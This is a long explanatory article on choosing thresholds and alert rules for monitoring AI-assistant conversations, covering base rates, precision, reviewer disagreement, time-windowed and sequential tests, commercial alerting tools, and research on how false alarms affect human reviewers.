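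With a fixed quota, though, the threshold changes with the traffic. Suppose a news story triples the number of incidents to 300 a day. The stricter threshold would now produce about 1,240 alerts, and the quota would drop the 160 with the lowest scores, including some real incidents. On a quiet day, reviewers would read weak alerts to fill the quota. The operator also can't rank a day's conversations until the day ends. A threat to do something at nine the next morning may need a response sooner, so the operator would have to estimate today's threshold from recent scores.

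A quota makes it important to use the limited reading time well. *Technological Solutions to Online Toxicity* describes CoToMoD, a benchmark that Google's Jigsaw unit built for this situation. CoToMoD evaluates a classifier and its human moderators as one system, and one of its measures is "review efficiency". A classifier can do well on its own and still send moderators mostly cases where their judgement does not change the outcome.

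Operators can also use two thresholds. Software acts alone on anything above the upper one, a person decides about anything between the two, and everything below the lower one goes through. This works well where software can handle the clear cases, such as obvious spam. It suits threats less well, because the most alarming conversations most need a person's judgment. For threats, the upper threshold could instead separate alerts that ring somebody's phone from those that wait in the queue.

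Conversations that score between the two thresholds can also go to a slower, more careful check before any person sees them. In the example, there are 9,014 of these, and 15 are incidents. Suppose a second classifier passes on 12 of the 15 incidents and 5% of the harmless conversations, or about 450. Together with the 1,080 alerts above the stricter threshold, reviewers would get about 1,542 alerts containing 92 incidents. Seventeen or eighteen people could read them, whereas it would take 113 people to find 95 incidents with the looser threshold. The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. A second classifier trained much like the first might pass on most of the same harmless conversations.

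An operator can test a new threshold on past scores before adopting it, whichever method it uses to set the threshold. Moderation API gives its customers a slider on a chart of recent scores and counts how many recent items would have become flagged or stopped being flagged. This count predicts the change in workload quite well, but it doesn't show how many of those items were incidents, so somebody still has to read a sample of them.

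### Why ROC curves can mislead when incidents are rare

Researchers often compare classifiers across all possible thresholds using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. An ideal classifier would reach the top left corner, where it finds every incident and raises no false alarms.

Both thresholds in the example are very close to that corner. On a chart 10 centimetres wide, the looser threshold is 1 millimetre from the left edge and the stricter one is 0.1 millimetres from it. If straight lines join the two points to each other and to the ends of the curve, the area under them is 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. The chart makes the classifier look excellent and the two thresholds look almost the same, even though the looser one needs 113 reviewers and the stricter one needs 12.

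A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall. Here both points lie near the bottom of the chart, at 0.9% and 7.4%, though the second is about eight times as high as the first. The charts differ so much because the false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by all 999,900 harmless conversations, while precision is the number of true alerts divided by all the alerts that somebody has to read. Nine thousand extra false alarms raise the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point but greatly reduce precision.

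A precision-recall curve is only useful for setting a threshold if its base rate is realistic. On a benchmark where half of the texts are harmful, the looser threshold has a precision of 99.0% and the stricter one 99.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% precision for a classifier even if 99% of its alerts would be false in live use. The ROC curve doesn't change with the base rate, so an operator can take a sensitivity and a false-positive rate from it and calculate the precision for its own traffic.

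Even this calculation needs a large test set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the roughly 700 harmless texts in Hu's benchmark would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. A classifier with an actual false-positive rate of 0.3% would have about a one-in-eight chance of raising no false alarms on this benchmark, but it would raise about 3,000 a day across a million daily conversations.

### What a better classifier changes

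Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more incidents. OpenAI claims to have done this with a tool that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, including new images that are not in databases of known material. It announced the tool on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

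According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI found that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as its existing system. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

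The evidence for the 48% figure is still thin. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's estimate from an evaluation of user-uploaded images, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early tests with partners. Either way, the figure is relative to OpenAI's previous tool and doesn't establish absolute precision, which could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

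Newsroom America also reports figures provided by some partners. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure excludes lower-scoring flags and the second counts bans rather than confirmed images, so neither shows the precision an operator would get at its chosen threshold.

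Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* argues that a safety engineer choosing a detection tool typically cannot find out how many AI-generated images it misses or how well it works across genders and skin tones. As a result, teams set thresholds incorrectly and send their reviewers to the wrong cases. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, which makes free safety software, explains that applicants for OpenAI's tool must at least have a way for people to review flagged material and report it to the US clearing house for such reports.

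An equal improvement in the invented text example would cut the looser threshold's alerts from 10,094 to about 5,250, still including 95 incidents. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.8%, and the operator would need 59 reviewers instead of 113. Alternatively, the operator could keep all 113 reviewers and lower the threshold to find more incidents. Text classifiers may not be able to improve as much, however, because an image usually contains the evidence of abuse, while the message about the thing by the door omits the fact needed to judge it.

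### The forum post that called an episode "silly"

Discourse, a company that makes software for online forums, had trouble with thresholds in practice. Its toxicity module scored every new post and chat message in seven categories, including insults, threats and identity attacks. Administrators could set a separate threshold for each category, and the module could automatically flag a post if any score exceeded its threshold. This made false alarms add up across categories. If each category wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless posts, the module would flag 0.7% of them.

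An administrator called Shauny complained that the module, with its threshold at 80, had flagged a post for calling a television episode "silly". Shauny raised the threshold to 90, guessing that the scale ended at 100, and asked which value would avoid such mistakes but still protect the community. The reply from Discourse gave no number. It acknowledged reports that the module was too sensitive for most communities. Another administrator had to ask whether a higher threshold was stricter or more lenient. (It flags less, so it is more lenient.)

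Discourse later explained that the module worked well for forums with no tolerance for typical toxicity, such as those run by brands, but flagged too much on more relaxed ones. Changing the threshold could not fully solve this, because the module's fixed definition of toxicity differed from that of many communities. An administrator could raise the threshold until "silly" got through, but any real insult with a lower score would then get through as well.

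Discourse decided to replace the module with language models that follow an administrator's written instructions. Its reasons included "confusing threshold metrics", the single fixed model and poor performance. The change was under way by August 2024, when Murtaza (2024) posted an update in *What's next for Toxicity detection in Discourse AI*. Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* describes a set-up in which the administrator chooses a word, such as "toxic", and the system acts when the model's answer contains it.

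An administrator who wants fewer flags now has to reword the instructions. Most people will find this easier to understand than a choice between thresholds of 80 and 90, and it lets a forum define toxicity for itself. But small adjustments are harder to make in words than with a number, and administrators can't easily predict how many flags a new wording will produce.

Some administrators were wary from the start. *More AI is here*, a post on the forum of Fedora, a free operating system, says that the module could only flag posts and that a person reviewed every flagged post. The administrator doubted it would work very well and planned to set the thresholds high enough to make false positives rare. That seems sensible on a forum, where a missed insult does limited harm and other members can report it. For threats of violence, the cost rule would call for a much lower threshold.

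These accounts come from a handful of administrators and from Discourse itself. They include no error rates and concern posts that people wrote to one another. They are good evidence that operators struggle to choose a threshold, but they do not show how often a similar one would fail on conversations with a language model.

### When reviewers disagree about what counts

Every count of false alarms and misses depends on someone's judgement about which conversations were breaches. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. No calibration test could answer this, because people disagree about which pictures belong in the category.

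Even trained experts often disagree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model replies about serious mental-health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. They were judging the model's replies, not whether the user was in danger, so people reviewing alerts might agree more or less often. If two experts agree 75% of the time, a classifier that perfectly copied the first would still be wrong in a quarter of cases according to the second.

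When breaches are rare, two reviewers can have a high rate of agreement and still disagree completely about the cases that matter. Suppose they read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 10 as threats, with no overlap. They still agree on 980 conversations, or 98%.

The operator's definition of an incident can also change how good a threshold looks. In another invented test, three reviewers label 1,000 conversations for threats, and the classifier raises 40 alerts.

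| A conversation is an incident if | Incidents | Incidents among the 40 alerts | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one reviewer calls it a threat | 30 | 25 | 83% | 63% |
| at least two do | 12 | 11 | 92% | 28% |
| all three do | 5 | 5 | 100% | 13% |

With the same classifier and threshold, an operator that had promised 95% sensitivity would meet that target under the last definition but not under the other two. The operator should keep all three votes for each conversation, because a single majority label would hide this difference.

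How an operator should handle a split vote depends on why the reviewers disagree. If they are unsure of a fact, such as whether the broadband customer has a bat or a router by the door, the votes are a rough guide to the probability of each answer. If one reviewer in three thinks the customer is dangerous, the probability of danger is probably well above 0.2%, the threshold that the cost rule gives for a ratio of 500, so an operator using that rule should raise the alert. Recording the message as harmless by majority vote would discard that reviewer's warning.

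Reviewers may instead agree on the facts but disagree about the rule, as with "silly", and neither more information about the post nor a more accurate classifier would resolve that. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide whether mild mockery is a breach, record the decision with examples, and have the test conversations relabelled. Until then, the operator cannot tell whether a different threshold would reduce errors or only favour one reviewer's reading of the rule over another's.

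Reviewers make labelling mistakes even when they all agree on the rule, and those mistakes matter more when incidents are rare. If reviewers labelled all of the million conversations and wrongly marked one harmless conversation in a thousand, they would record about 1,000 mistaken incidents beside the 100 real ones. Any sensitivity calculated from those labels would mostly measure how well the classifier reproduced the reviewers' mistakes. If a second reviewer with the same error rate checked every marked conversation, and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, only about one mistaken incident would remain. Real reviewers' mistakes are not independent, since the same ambiguous joke can fool both, so more would probably remain.

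## Turning scores into alerts with time windows, rates and grouping

A threshold determines which messages the software flags. A firing rule then determines which flags, or how many, trigger an alert. A rule can be based on one message, the share of messages flagged in the last hour, a change since last month, or one person's messages over several weeks.

### Matching the rule to the danger

A credible threat needs a rule that fires on a single item. The customer with something by the door sent only one message, and the engineer was due the next morning. In the invented month of 10,000 conversations, only 0.2% were incidents, so a rule that required threats to exceed 1% of traffic would probably never fire.

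For toxic replies, alerting on the rate of flags over a time window usually works better than alerting on each flag. One rude reply does limited harm, and the scorer's mistakes will produce a few flags on most days. The operator mainly needs to know whether a faulty update has made the assistant ruder to everybody. The alert might fire when more than 1% of the last hour's replies are flagged.

An operator who doesn't know what rate is normal can compare new traffic with old. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for toxicity moderation, compares each new batch of texts with a reference batch on five measures, including one that covers the rate and average score of identity attacks. If the operator keeps updating the reference batch with recent traffic, the comparison adapts to harmless changes, but a slow decline can go unnoticed because each week is compared only with the week before. A fixed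 reference avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date.

Some dangers appear only across several messages from one account. Someone might ask on Monday when engineers start work, on Wednesday whether they come alone and on Friday what van they drive, and no single message would cross the threshold. Microsoft gives customers of its Azure OpenAI service an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each user, based on the user's requests and behaviour. It also shows the score's trend and the number and share of abusive requests in each category. OpenAI also acts on individual user identifiers, and may delay a reply while it runs further checks or block an identifier from its GPT-5 models after a high-confidence violation.

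Alert rules for accounts have to allow for how many messages each person sends. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless person who sends 500 messages has a 39% chance of at least one flag, against 0.5% for someone who sends five. A rule based on the share of messages flagged is instead too sensitive for people who send few messages, because a single flag is 20% of five messages. Requiring both a minimum count and a minimum share, say three flags and 2% of messages, reduces both problems.

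Detecting a bias disparity requires comparing groups, usually over weeks, because the refusal rate across all customers can stay steady while one group's refusals rise and another's fall.

### How often chance sets off a rate alert

Suppose an assistant handles 40 messages a minute. Policy events normally make up 0.5% of them, and an alert fires when these events exceed 1% of messages in a time window. Nothing is wrong with the assistant, so every alert is a false alarm.

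| Window | Messages | Events expected | Events needed to fire | Chance of firing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200 | 1 | 3 | 8% | 23 a day |
| 15 minutes | 600 | 3 | 7 | 3.3% | 3 a day |
| 50 minutes | 2,000 | 10 | 21 | 0.16% | about one in three weeks |

In a five-minute window, two extra events are enough to trigger the alert, and this happens by chance about once in every 12 or 13 windows. In a 50-minute window, it would take 11 extra events.

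The longer window slows detection. If the true rate jumps to 3%, a full five-minute window will catch it 94% of the time. The 50-minute rule may not fire until its window closes, and by then the assistant could have produced about 60 policy events. The operator could recalculate the 50-minute rate every five minutes, which would usually catch this jump in 10 to 15 minutes. But each extra check could also trigger an alert by chance, so false alarms would come somewhat more often than once in three weeks.

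The figures in the table also hold only if events occur independently, which they often don't in real traffic. Suppose each angry conversation produces three policy events within a few minutes. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but one such conversation now triggers the five-minute rule, and about 28% of windows will contain one. The rule then produces about 82 false alarms a day instead of 23. Counting affected conversations or users instead of messages removes most of this problem.

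Rate alerts can also mislead when traffic is low. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook on running reliable online services, notes that at ten requests an hour, one failure is a 10% failure rate. Google suggests sending artificial requests, combining related services, or using a longer window. An operator could send the assistant test prompts overnight, which would show whether an update had made its replies toxic but not whether a customer was making threats. The operator could also require a minimum sample, such as 500 messages, before a rate alert can fire. The single-item rule for threats should stay on at any traffic level.

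### How much data a bias alert needs

The gap between two refusal rates is much harder to measure than most dashboards suggest. Take the earlier refusal rates of 6% and 9%, and suppose the broadband company has 200 requests from each group. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The 3-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the assistant refused both groups equally often, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 requests per group, the standard error falls to 0.83 points and the same gap is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance would produce that only about three times in 10,000.

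Small groups take a long time to supply enough data. A group that makes up 5% of the 10,000 monthly conversations provides 500 a month. The company would need about 740 conversations from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 6% and 9%, at the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors. Those would take about six weeks to collect, so a bias alert that runs every five minutes would mostly reflect noise for this company.

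A very large company, by contrast, might have 500,000 requests per group. Even a gap of 0.2 points would then be nearly four standard errors, though few people would want an alert about it. The rule should therefore set a minimum gap as well as a minimum number of standard errors. Even a gap that meets both minimums may only mean that the groups asked for different things.

### Watching many groups at once

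A company that compares ten groups with everybody else on five categories of harm makes 50 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of 2.5 false alarms per check. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Running the check daily for 30 days involves 1,500 comparisons and produces about 75 false alarms.

The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons and a total of 5%, each comparison gets 0.1%, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 3.3 standard errors. The gap with 2,000 requests per group would still set off the alert. But if the company spread the same 5% over all 1,500 comparisons in the month, the cutoff would be about 4.1, and that gap would no longer set it off. Checking less often, or leaving out categories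 where nobody would act on a gap, reduces sensitivity less than raising the cutoff this far.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how quickly false alarms accumulate under daily monitoring by simulating 30 days of census records, with 14 features, in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a common drift detector, sorts values into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. With its standard limit of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on between one and two days with 200. The data were unrelated to language models, but a toxicity score sorted into ten bins would have the same problem with small batches.

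Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but made detection somewhat less sensitive. His detailed results don't really support the claim about false alarms, since they list the same number of false-alarm days with and without the correction. The arithmetic behind the correction is sound, but this experiment adds little evidence for using it.

### Combining a long window with a short one

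Google's engineers use two time windows together. They start from a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding in any 30 days. The other 0.1% is the "error budget", the share of requests they allow to fail. The burn rate measures how fast failures use up this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over ten minutes exceeds 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target, Google calculates. A long window prevents this, but its average stays high well after the fault has ended.

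Under the combined rule, the software calculates the burn rate over the past hour and over the past five minutes, and sends an alert only when both are above 14.4, which for this target means a failure rate of 1.44%. The long window ensures that the fault has used about 2% of the month's budget, and the short one ensures that it is still going on. When the fault ends, the burn rate over the short window drops below the limit within about five minutes and the alert stops. Google recommends a short window about one-twelfth as long as the long one. It also recommends a second pair of windows, one of six hours and one of 30 minutes, with a burn rate limit of 6. An alert from either pair goes to an engineer immediately, while slower burns over one or three days create a ticket for later.

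In the toxicity example, the alert could require both the 50-minute and five-minute rates to exceed 1%. Suppose 5% of replies are toxic for 20 minutes and then the fault ends. The 50-minute rate would stay above 1% for about 44 more minutes, but the combined alert would stop within about five. It would not detect the fault faster than the 50-minute window alone. It also doesn't suit threats, because no operator would set a budget for them.

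Google advises against a rule that waits until the rate stays above the limit for a set time. If the service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, a rule with a ten-minute wait never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports another limit of such rules for detecting failures inside a single model reply. Requiring up to 64 flagged tokens (pieces of words) in a row allowed a lower threshold with the same number of false alarms, so the detector flagged more tokens, but the first alarm came no earlier.

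### Tests designed for continuous watching

Ordinary significance tests assume that somebody checks the data only once. An operator who checks every five minutes will eventually see a significant result by chance. Sequential tests account for repeated checks by carrying evidence forward from one check to the next.

One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the rule in its usual form:

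new total = max(0, old total + new value − normal value − allowance)

The software raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, then resets the total to zero. In the toxicity example, the limit is 6, and a five-minute window normally has one policy event. The software allows for one more by subtracting 2 from each window's count, so the total grows only when events exceed 1% of messages.

| Window | Policy events | Calculation | Total |
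|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 2 | 6, alarm |

At the normal rate of 0.5%, this rule raises a false alarm about once every 23 days, roughly as often as the 50-minute window does. But it would catch a jump to 3% in about ten minutes and a rise to 1.5% in about half an hour. It would be slow to catch a rise to exactly 1%, because the total would drift up and down with no steady trend.

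Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee. As Dai, Garcia and colleagues define them, if nothing has changed, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm stays below a set level, however long it runs. One version works like a fair bet with a starting stake of 1. In the toxicity example, every policy event doubles the stake and every other message reduces it by 0.5%. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 20. At the normal rate, the gains and losses balance out on average, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20.

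If the rate rises to 1.5% just as the test starts, the stake reaches 20 after about 600 messages, or 15 minutes. But after a quiet day, the stake has shrunk to almost nothing, and the test would need about seven hours to catch the same rise. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it keeps raising false alarms at a steady rate for as long as it runs. An operator can also restart the betting test at set times, such as after each model update, as long as the restarts share one limit on false alarms.

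### Sequential tests on language models

Researchers have begun to try these tests on language models, mostly with past or artificial data. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) replayed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and tracked topics with anytime-valid tests, dividing the permitted error among the topics. A test for growth in posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist raised an alert as early as 29 October 2024, which they say was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect.

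The result depended heavily on how the software defined the topic. The definition learned from the forum's first 16 weeks produced no alert, while increasing the number of topics usually moved the alert by only a few weeks. The researchers also knew from their retrospective analysis that therapy would matter. A test for posts thanking ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and nobody in 2024 would have had much reason to act on it. The result is still a useful example of a slow change that no rule on single messages could have found.

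*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) monitored the scores of four guard classifiers to detect changes in traffic. The main method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed earlier sample. It caught 86.8% of 800 artificial changes with no alarm before the change or on an unchanged comparison stream. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 messages on average. The test was probably easy because mostly harmful prompts suddenly replaced harmless ones.

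In a simulation, Leong found that CUSUM detected a steady 4% of changed messages after about 930 messages, while the window method needed 20%. But more varied harmless traffic, such as code and creative writing, raised the window method's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM produced false alarms on nearly every stream in one run on the varied traffic, but its false-alarm rate barely increased in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness. This is a single-author preprint, but its warning about test traffic seems sound.

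Limits set on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also fired on 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues that had not drifted.

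Results are better on narrower tasks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trained a CUSUM detector to detect when a model starts making things up in the middle of a reply. Among the cases it caught, the CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

The closest evidence on bias comes from medicine. *KAISEN* (2026) ran a CUSUM test on a fairness gap in models that predict patients' risk of disease. At a moderate limit, all 27 false alarms came from 5 of the 48 runs, and the test missed eight real changes. A stricter limit eliminated the false alarms but delayed detection, leaving a worsened model in use for longer. The study recommends no default limit because each operator must first decide how many false alarms it can accept, then set the limit using its own data.

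### What current products allow

Commercial monitoring products mostly offer simple rules. Maxim's *How to Set Up Alerts and Notifications?* describes alerts on toxicity, bias and other scores. The operator chooses how many failures within what period trigger an alert, and sends it to Slack, a workplace chat service, or PagerDuty, which contacts on-call staff. In Maxim's examples, one reply with a toxicity score of 0.8 triggers an alert, as does one failed bias check in 15 minutes. The bias rule can catch a prejudiced sentence but not unequal refusal rates. Because Maxim counts failures rather than calculating a rate, a limit that works at night may trigger constant alerts at noon, when traffic is heavier.

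LangChain's LangSmith can alert on an average, a percentage or a count, over a window of either 5 or 15 minutes. In the toxicity example, even the 15-minute window would cause about three false alarms a day. Raising the limit from 1% to 1.5% would reduce them to one every nine or ten days, but smaller rises would then take longer to catch. LangSmith can show which past data points would have set off an alert, so the operator can see some of these effects before switching the rule on. Neither Maxim nor LangSmith lists a minimum number of messages among its alert settings.

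Langfuse, which makes software for recording and evaluating language-model applications, allows longer windows, such as one hour. Langfuse (2026) announced in September that users can create an alert from an evaluator, the tool that scores the replies. The software fills in the measure and the filters, but the user has to choose the threshold. Notices can go to Slack, to GitHub (a service for managing code) or to the operator's own software. The maximum number of alerts ranges from 2 to 100, depending on the plan, and the 50 comparisons in the bias example would use up the Pro plan's allowance.

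Google's combined rule is available ready-made for general service monitoring. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* follows Google's recommendations, pairing a one-hour window with a five-minute window and a six-hour window with a 30-minute window. A deployer could probably apply the rule to toxic replies by counting each one as a failed request.

### Grouping duplicate alerts

One fault can set off several alerts. Google warns that a sudden failure may exceed the limits for the five-minute, one-hour and six-hour windows at once, and so send three notices unless the software suppresses the extras. Some products leave suppression to the service that receives the notices. LangChain, for example, attaches an identifier for the alert rule, which the service can use to recognise repeats.

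Grouping safety alerts by that identifier alone would combine separate incidents. If two broadband customers threaten two different engineers on the same afternoon, both alerts come from the same rule. Software that treated the second as a repeat would hide it, and the operator would miss an incident that the classifier had caught. The software should therefore group threat alerts only when they share an account or conversation as well as a rule. If one customer sends six threatening messages, the reviewer gets one alert with six flags. Toxic replies from the assistant should instead be grouped across customers. When a faulty update makes the assistant insult 300 customers, the 300 flags belong in one alert because they have one cause.

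Groups of alerts also need an end point. If a customer's first message looked like a joke and the reviewer closed the alert, a more specific message two days later should open a new alert. Even while an alert is open, a much higher score should trigger a new notice, because the reviewer may have set the case aside based on the first message.

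## How false alarms and rare incidents change human responses

An alert cannot stop an attack until somebody acts on it, and people judge each new alert partly by earlier ones. If jokes triggered the last twenty alerts about the broadband company's customers, the operations team may be slower to open the next one. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, but mostly in tasks involving gauges, baggage images and aircraft. Very little of this work directly tests alerts about conversations with a language model, so whether a finding applies depends on how similar a reviewer's job is to the task studied.

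### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. The broadband reviewer complies when she opens an alert and looks into it. She relies on the system when she does her other work and leaves the unflagged conversations unread.

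One influential claim is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, which would be a sensible way to react. In the invented month of 10,000 conversations, 16 of the 100 alerts were real, and 9,896 of the 9,900 unflagged conversations were harmless. If the false alarms doubled from 84 to 168, only about 9% of alerts would be real, but 99.96% of unflagged conversations would still be harmless. The reviewer would have less reason to respond quickly to an alert, but no new reason to read the unflagged conversations.

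Misses are harder for a reviewer to react to, because she seldom hears about them. Even if she did, she couldn't read 9,900 conversations a month. A review team has to rely on its software to some extent, whether or not the reviewers trust it.

### The joystick and the gauge

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two responses separate. In their experiment, 32 students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge to see whether its reading had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the reading left the range in half of them.

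Some students had no help with the gauge. For the others, a synthesised voice announced a failure by saying "one". Some of these students had a perfect aid, some had one that raised many false alarms, and some had one that missed most failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Average response time when the aid announced a failure |
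|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no announcement) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid signalled a failure, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long, and were slower than students with no aid at all. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they still took the aid seriously. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge before answering, though they also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

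In the joystick task, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target clearly worse than those with the perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alarm. The simple version of the claim, that false alarms affect only compliance, does not predict this. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge anyway, which means that false alarms had reduced their reliance as well.

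Dixon and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could make the whole aid seem unreliable. The frequent announcements themselves may also have distracted participants. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. The experiment was also small, with eight students per group before they excluded one for unusually poor tracking.

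Some of this matters less for a safety reviewer than for a pilot, because checking before acting is her job and an extra second barely lengthens a four-minute review. A general loss of trust could matter more. Unlike the students, who could watch the gauge themselves, she can't watch every conversation, but if she stopped trusting the alerts she might run her own keyword searches or wait for customers to complain. The experiment may understate the problem, because 56% of the alarms from its false-alarm-prone aid were true, compared with 16% of alerts in the invented month.

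### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to a mixture of true and false alarms by answering roughly the share they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

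Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The loss would be much greater in a review queue. If the broadband reviewer opened 16 of her 100 alerts at random because about 16% are usually real, she would find two or three of the 16 incidents. Under the cost rule for thresholds, she would open all 100, because a 16% chance of a threat easily justifies four minutes of reading.

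She would probably do better than that, because she may see a score or the first line of a message before choosing. Once she opens an alert, she can judge the conversation, and the alarm history matters less. Matching is therefore mainly a danger when reviewers decide which alerts to open, especially if they can clear the rest from the queue unread.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to help at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

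Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They measured the size of each effect, not only its statistical significance, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group, and one was the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have located a crossing point.

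The 70% figure is also easy to misread. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including its correct silences. By this measure the system in the invented month is 99.1% reliable, although only 16% of its alerts are real. A system that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.8%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It easily passed their 65% mark when they counted all its correct silences and fell well short when they counted none. Leaving out correct silences lowers the invented system's reliability to 15%.

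Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's precision and how much it helped, though precision seems a more natural measure for a review queue. In one of the studies they used (St. John and Manes, 2002), students did much better at an artificial visual search with an aid whose alerts were right only 23% of the time. These students had no other task. An operations team that handles alerts between other duties is more like the students with the joystick, so the same aid might help the team less. Neither 70% reliability nor any fixed precision is a sound minimum for a safety alert.

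### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

The strongest evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect comes from studies of people at work. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 alerts warning controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

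Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts ignored more true alerts or responded to them later, as would be expected if false alerts had reduced compliance. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the extra ones did not appear to be true alerts. The conference version, Wickens, Rice and colleagues' *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and also reports that a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

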